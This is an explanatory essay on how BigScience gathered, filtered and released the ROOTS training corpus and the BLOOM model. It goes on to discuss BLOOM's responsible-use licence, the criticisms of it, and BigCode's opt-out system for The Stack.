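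Much of the data for AI still comes from copying websites in bulk, according to *VIADUCT* (2026), which proposes experiments with other ways of sharing data in the EU. *Culturally-Grounded Governance for Multilingual Language Models* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) finds that most governance frameworks still assume mainly English data, and that marginalised language communities have few ways to hold developers to account.

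## What was applied to the training data and the model

BigScience followed some of the governance proposal's rules when it built ROOTS, but it could not get consent for much of the text. It had more control over BLOOM itself and set the terms of use in a licence.

### Choosing the sources

Laurençon and colleagues report that 62 per cent of ROOTS, measured in bytes, came from sources that participants selected and documented. The other 38 per cent came from OSCAR, a ready-made collection of text from the web.

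Participants started with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages. Any group of three or more fluent speakers could add another if they agreed to choose its sources and guide the processing. Le Scao and colleagues present this requirement as a precaution, because collections that rely on software to identify the language often have faults that only a speaker would notice.

Volunteers listed 252 sources in a shared catalogue, partly at hackathons with groups such as Masakhane, a network of researchers who work on African languages. They also proposed 456 websites to widen the geographical coverage. The team took these sites' pages from the archives of Common Crawl, which regularly copies a large part of the web. The team recorded each document's origin and kept the sources separate until the last stages of processing. This made it possible to trace a passage to its source, which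 a host would need to do to handle a removal request.

The 62 per cent figure is a poor measure of consent. It includes pages from Common Crawl's archives, as well as WuDao, a web-based collection that supplied much of the Chinese text. Somebody chose these sources, but most of the people who wrote the text had no say.

The languages are also very unevenly represented. English makes up 30 per cent of ROOTS, Simplified Chinese 16 per cent and French 13 per cent. The Niger-Congo languages of Africa, which include Swahili and Yoruba, together make up about 0.4 gigabytes of the 1.6-terabyte corpus. Chitumbuka has 170 kilobytes, roughly the length of a short novel. Laurençon and colleagues acknowledge that their reliance on medium and large digital sources favours privileged voices.

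### Permission

BigScience asked data providers for explicit permission "whenever possible". Le Scao and colleagues give AI2, which manages a collection of scientific papers called S2ORC, and the French newspaper *Le Monde* as examples. They don't say how many providers BigScience asked or how many refused.

BigScience could not realistically ask for consent to use the web crawl, since it is next to impossible to identify everyone who wrote part of it. Laurençon and colleagues describe a tension between using this text and the values of consent and privacy, but they had two reasons for using it. Earlier models had relied heavily on web crawls, so BLOOM would have been hard to compare with them if it had not used one. The selected sources also provided only about two thirds of the text needed to make the best use of the computer time. BigScience could have trained on less text, though the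 model would probably have performed worse, so it in effect chose scale over consent.

Because of a bug, the GitHub code in ROOTS came only from projects under the GPL. GitHub is a site where programmers share their work, and the GPL is a licence that requires anyone who distributes a modified version of a program to do so on the same terms. It is unsettled whether that duty extends to a model trained on the code.

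### Spam and personal information

The web crawl contained a lot of spam and machine-generated text. The team measured features such as repetition and the share of common grammatical words, and discarded documents that fell outside set limits. Native speakers chose the limits for each language. The filters removed 5 per cent of the Basque documents and 49 per cent of the Bengali ones.

One filter looked for words typical of pornography. Le Scao and colleagues note that a similar block list in an earlier project had also removed text in African American English and text connected with LGBTQ+ people. BigScience therefore told its volunteers to keep insults, medical terms and any word referring to race or sexual orientation off the filter's word list.

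The team removed personal information with regular expressions, which are patterns that a computer can search for. An email address, for example, has some characters, an @ sign and a domain name. Laurençon and colleagues list four kinds of information that they searched for:

- email addresses
- social media usernames
- IP addresses, which identify devices on the internet
- long identifiers such as phone and credit card numbers

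Names and most facts about people have no such pattern. If a web page contained the invented sentence "Call Maria Silva on 555 010 9999 about her asthma", the filter should remove the number but would leave the name and the illness.

As part of an earlier plan to deal with names, volunteers built muliwai, a tool that used language models to find them in over 100 languages. It also translated each passage and searched the translation as a check. The team didn't use it on ROOTS because there was too much text, too little time and no full assessment of how the changes would affect training.

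Le Scao and colleagues write that they applied the simpler method to OSCAR, which they considered the greatest privacy risk, and accepted that it would sometimes delete harmless text. The selected sources, over 60 per cent of ROOTS, did not go through this step. Laurençon and colleagues call the removal "far from exhaustive" and credit Margaret Mitchell and Sasha Luccioni with leading the final version.

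### What BigScience released

BigScience made 223 of the 498 datasets in ROOTS available for download. Le Scao and colleagues explain that the choice depended on each dataset's licence, privacy risks and any agreement with the organisation that supplied it. Users had to commit to the ethical charter before downloading them. Researchers who needed the whole collection could apply through a form to join projects analysing it.

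This was more cautious than publishing everything, but much weaker than the governance proposal. Committing to a charter binds users much less than a contract that requires them to delete old copies. The proposal also favoured hosts in the providers' own countries, whereas BigScience gathered the datasets on Hugging Face's platform.

### BLOOM

BigScience trained BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, on text in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages, using 384 Nvidia A100 processors in the Jean Zay supercomputer. The training corpus, ROOTS, contains about 341 billion tokens. During training, new research suggested that large models benefit from more text than developers had assumed, so the team repeated some of the text to train on another 25 billion tokens.

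The charter made contributors responsible for environmental effects, and Le Scao and colleagues estimate the model's carbon emissions. Generating the electricity to train BLOOM emitted about 25 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with 70 tonnes for OPT, a Meta model of almost the same size. BLOOM used more electricity than OPT, but it was trained in France, which gets most of its power from nuclear plants. Including emissions from making the equipment and keeping it running while idle, BLOOM's total was about 81 tonnes.

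The exact release date is slightly uncertain. The model card in Hugging Face's *Add link to license article and FAQ* gives an estimated date of 11 July 2022, and GENCI announced the model the next day.

On a set of English tests, BLOOM was roughly as accurate as the original GPT-3 but behind newer models such as InstructGPT. The quality of its translations depended heavily on the language. Le Scao and colleagues scored them from 0 to 100 by how closely they matched human translations. BLOOM scored 45 from English to French, slightly better than a much smaller specialised translation model, but only 1.3 from Swahili to Yoruba, even though its training text included both languages.

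Open models have since come much closer to the best closed ones: on 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was 93 days behind, by the calculation of Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

### The licence

The idea of using a licence to control how people use an AI system predates BLOOM. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed it as a legally enforceable addition to government regulation. Responsible AI Licenses, an initiative that promotes the approach, says in *From RAIL to Open RAIL* that such a licence must restrict certain uses and require anyone who passes the system on to keep those restrictions.

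BigScience first considered banning commercial use. Jernite and colleagues explain in the fourth article of their series that commercial use proved hard to define and often had little to do with the risk of harm. For example, a hospital could misuse the model without making a profit, and a company could sell a harmless translation service.

The licence that BigScience (2022) adopted in May therefore allows commercial use. Its main clauses work as follows:

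- **Free use (clauses 2 and 3).** Anyone may use, copy, modify and share the model without paying. The permission is worldwide and covers both copyright and patents.
- **Passing on the restrictions (clause 4).** Anyone who shares the model must include the restrictions in their own agreement with users, supply a copy of the licence and mark any files they have changed. They may add other terms.
- **Forbidden uses (clause 5).** Users must avoid the 13 uses in an attachment and require their own users to do the same.
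- **Output (clause 6).** BigScience claims no rights in the text that people generate, and users are responsible for it.
- **Updates (clause 7).** BigScience may restrict use that breaks the licence, remotely if necessary. Users must make reasonable efforts to run the latest version.

The definitions make these duties broad. Offering BLOOM through a website counts as sharing it, even if nobody downloads the weights. The restrictions also cover a model trained on BLOOM's output to imitate it. The licence does not cover ROOTS, whose sources have their own terms. BLOOM's source code is under Apache 2.0, an ordinary open source licence.

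For example, a company could adapt BLOOM to answer customers' questions and charge shops for the service. It would have to tell customers that a machine wrote the answers and put the restrictions in its contracts with the shops. A pharmacy that used the service to give medical advice would break the restrictions.

The 13 forbidden uses fall into five rough groups:

| Concern | Forbidden uses |
|---|---|
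| Crime and abuse | Breaking the law; exploiting or harming minors; defaming or harassing people; exploiting a group's vulnerabilities to influence behaviour in a harmful way |
| Deception | Spreading falsehoods to cause harm; impersonating others; publishing text without saying that a machine wrote it |
| Privacy | Producing or spreading personal information that could harm someone |
| Discrimination | Treating people worse because of legally protected characteristics; discriminating against or harming them because of their social behaviour or personality |
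| Serious decisions | Fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights; medical advice and interpretation of results; uses in justice, policing, immigration or asylum |

Jernite and colleagues write that the list drew on the model card, participants' opinions, scientific evidence and planned regulation. Writing the model card meant working out where BLOOM would be unreliable or open to misuse. The card treats medicine and law as outside the model's intended uses, because BLOOM can produce text that looks factual but is wrong. The licence prohibits some of the uses that the card advises against.

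They also cite articles 5 and 6 and Annex III of the draft EU AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021. Article 5 listed practices to prohibit. The licence's clause on exploiting vulnerable groups closely follows its wording, and the clause on social behaviour and personality resembles its ban on social scoring. Article 6 and Annex III identified high-risk uses, including policing, asylum and the courts. The draft would have allowed many of these under strict conditions, but the licence forbids them altogether. BigScience had no means of inspecting each system, so a ban was probably more practical.

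### Who wrote it

The licence names only "the participants of BigScience" as the party granting it. Jernite and colleagues credit several groups, including the law and ethics group, with the work on releasing the model. The clearest individual credits are for OpenRAIL-M, an August 2022 revision of the licence that other developers could use for their own models. In *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, Responsible AI Licenses lists Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis and Danish Contractor as contacts and acknowledges Jenny Lee's help. Muñoz Ferrandis and Contractor also co-wrote the article on BLOOM's release. None of these credits mentions Nikpoor.

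### Objections to the licence

Some critics find the terms unclear. The lawyer Kyle Mitchell examines the revised version in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (2023), but the passages he quotes are also in BLOOM's licence. Developers must make the restrictions "enforceable", but the text doesn't specify who can enforce them. Mitchell imagines a company adapting a BigScience model and someone using the result to harass him. It is unclear whether he or BigScience could sue the harasser, or whether the company would have to. He suggests giving people harmed by misuse an explicit right to enforce the terms.

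Another complaint, in *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, was that the clause requiring disclosure of machine-generated text was too broad. The researcher who raised it worked on hiding secret messages in ordinary-looking text, a technique that could help people evade censorship but would fail if the text were labeled as machine-generated. A BigScience member promised to discuss the point with others.

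Defenders of these licences respond to the general complaint by proposing standard wording. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024) recommends common clauses that developers can adapt for fields such as medicine, with software to help them. Common clauses would make licences easier to compare, but they wouldn't answer Mitchell's question unless they specified who could sue. Responsible AI Licenses says that the licensor decides whether and how to enforce the terms. This is awkward for BLOOM because its licensor is a large group of volunteers without a legal entity.

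Enforcement is difficult in other ways too. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, point out that developers usually can't see what people do with weights they have downloaded. Copyright may not protect the weights, since it normally requires a human author and a computer calculates them. If it doesn't, BigScience would have to rely more on contract law, and someone who got the weights from a third party could deny having agreed to a contract.

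Defenders largely accept the practical problem. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) call for ways to identify a model from its behaviour or output, and for public channels to report violations. They support such licences, and Contractor is a co-author, so they make a significant concession when they say that tools for tracking compliance are "severely lacking". Mitchell defends the licence better by arguing that a believable threat of legal action can deter people even if nobody sues. That threat would mostly deter companies with a reputation to protect, and would do little about anonymous abusers.

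The conflict with open source is more a matter of principle. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition, does not allow licences to exclude particular fields of use, as BLOOM's licence does. McDuff and colleagues acknowledge the contradiction. In an article for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Muñoz Ferrandis defends the licence as a balance between open access and responsible use, at a time when the main alternative was to keep a model closed. This defence is reasonable, but it doesn't make BLOOM open source. "Open access", the term in the BLOOM paper's title, is more accurate.

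### Use of such licences in 2025 and 2026

Developers still use licences with behavioural restrictions, though ordinary open source licences are much more common. In May 2025 McDuff and colleagues examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, almost 650,000 of which had a licence. They found that 12.1 per cent, apparently of the licensed models only, had use restrictions, while 61.5 per cent had open source licences. The 2024 paper on standardisation had found a share of over 20 per cent with use restrictions, but in a much smaller sample, so it is hard to tell whether these licences have become less popular.

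Chae and colleagues found that, of the 500 most-downloaded models on the site in January 2026, 17.8 per cent had custom licences with rules on use and 61.4 per cent had permissive open source licences. The custom group includes Meta's Llama licence as well as RAILs, so the 17.8 per cent figure reflects the spread of licences with rules on use more than the spread of BigScience's own text.

### BigCode's opt-out

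BigCode, a project that Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow started in 2022 to build models for writing code, adopted BigScience's open way of working and revised the licence. According to the OECD's *Using BigCode Open & Responsible AI License* (2023), the new version was meant to better address companies' concerns and encourage documentation.

BigCode went further than BigScience in letting people remove their work. It collected code from GitHub in a dataset called The Stack, which at first included only projects whose licences set few conditions. Programmers could enter their GitHub username on a web page to see which of their projects were in the dataset and ask BigCode to remove them. BigCode removed the projects of people who had opted out before training its model StarCoder, released in 2023. Anyone who downloaded The Stack also had to agree to keep their copy up to date,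 much as the BigScience proposal would have required.

This was easier for code than for web text, because a GitHub project is linked to an account, while a sentence on a web page often has no identifiable author. But BigCode used the code unless someone objected, so programmers had to hear about the dataset and check it themselves. A request that arrived after training could change later versions of The Stack, but not the StarCoder model that BigCode had already released.
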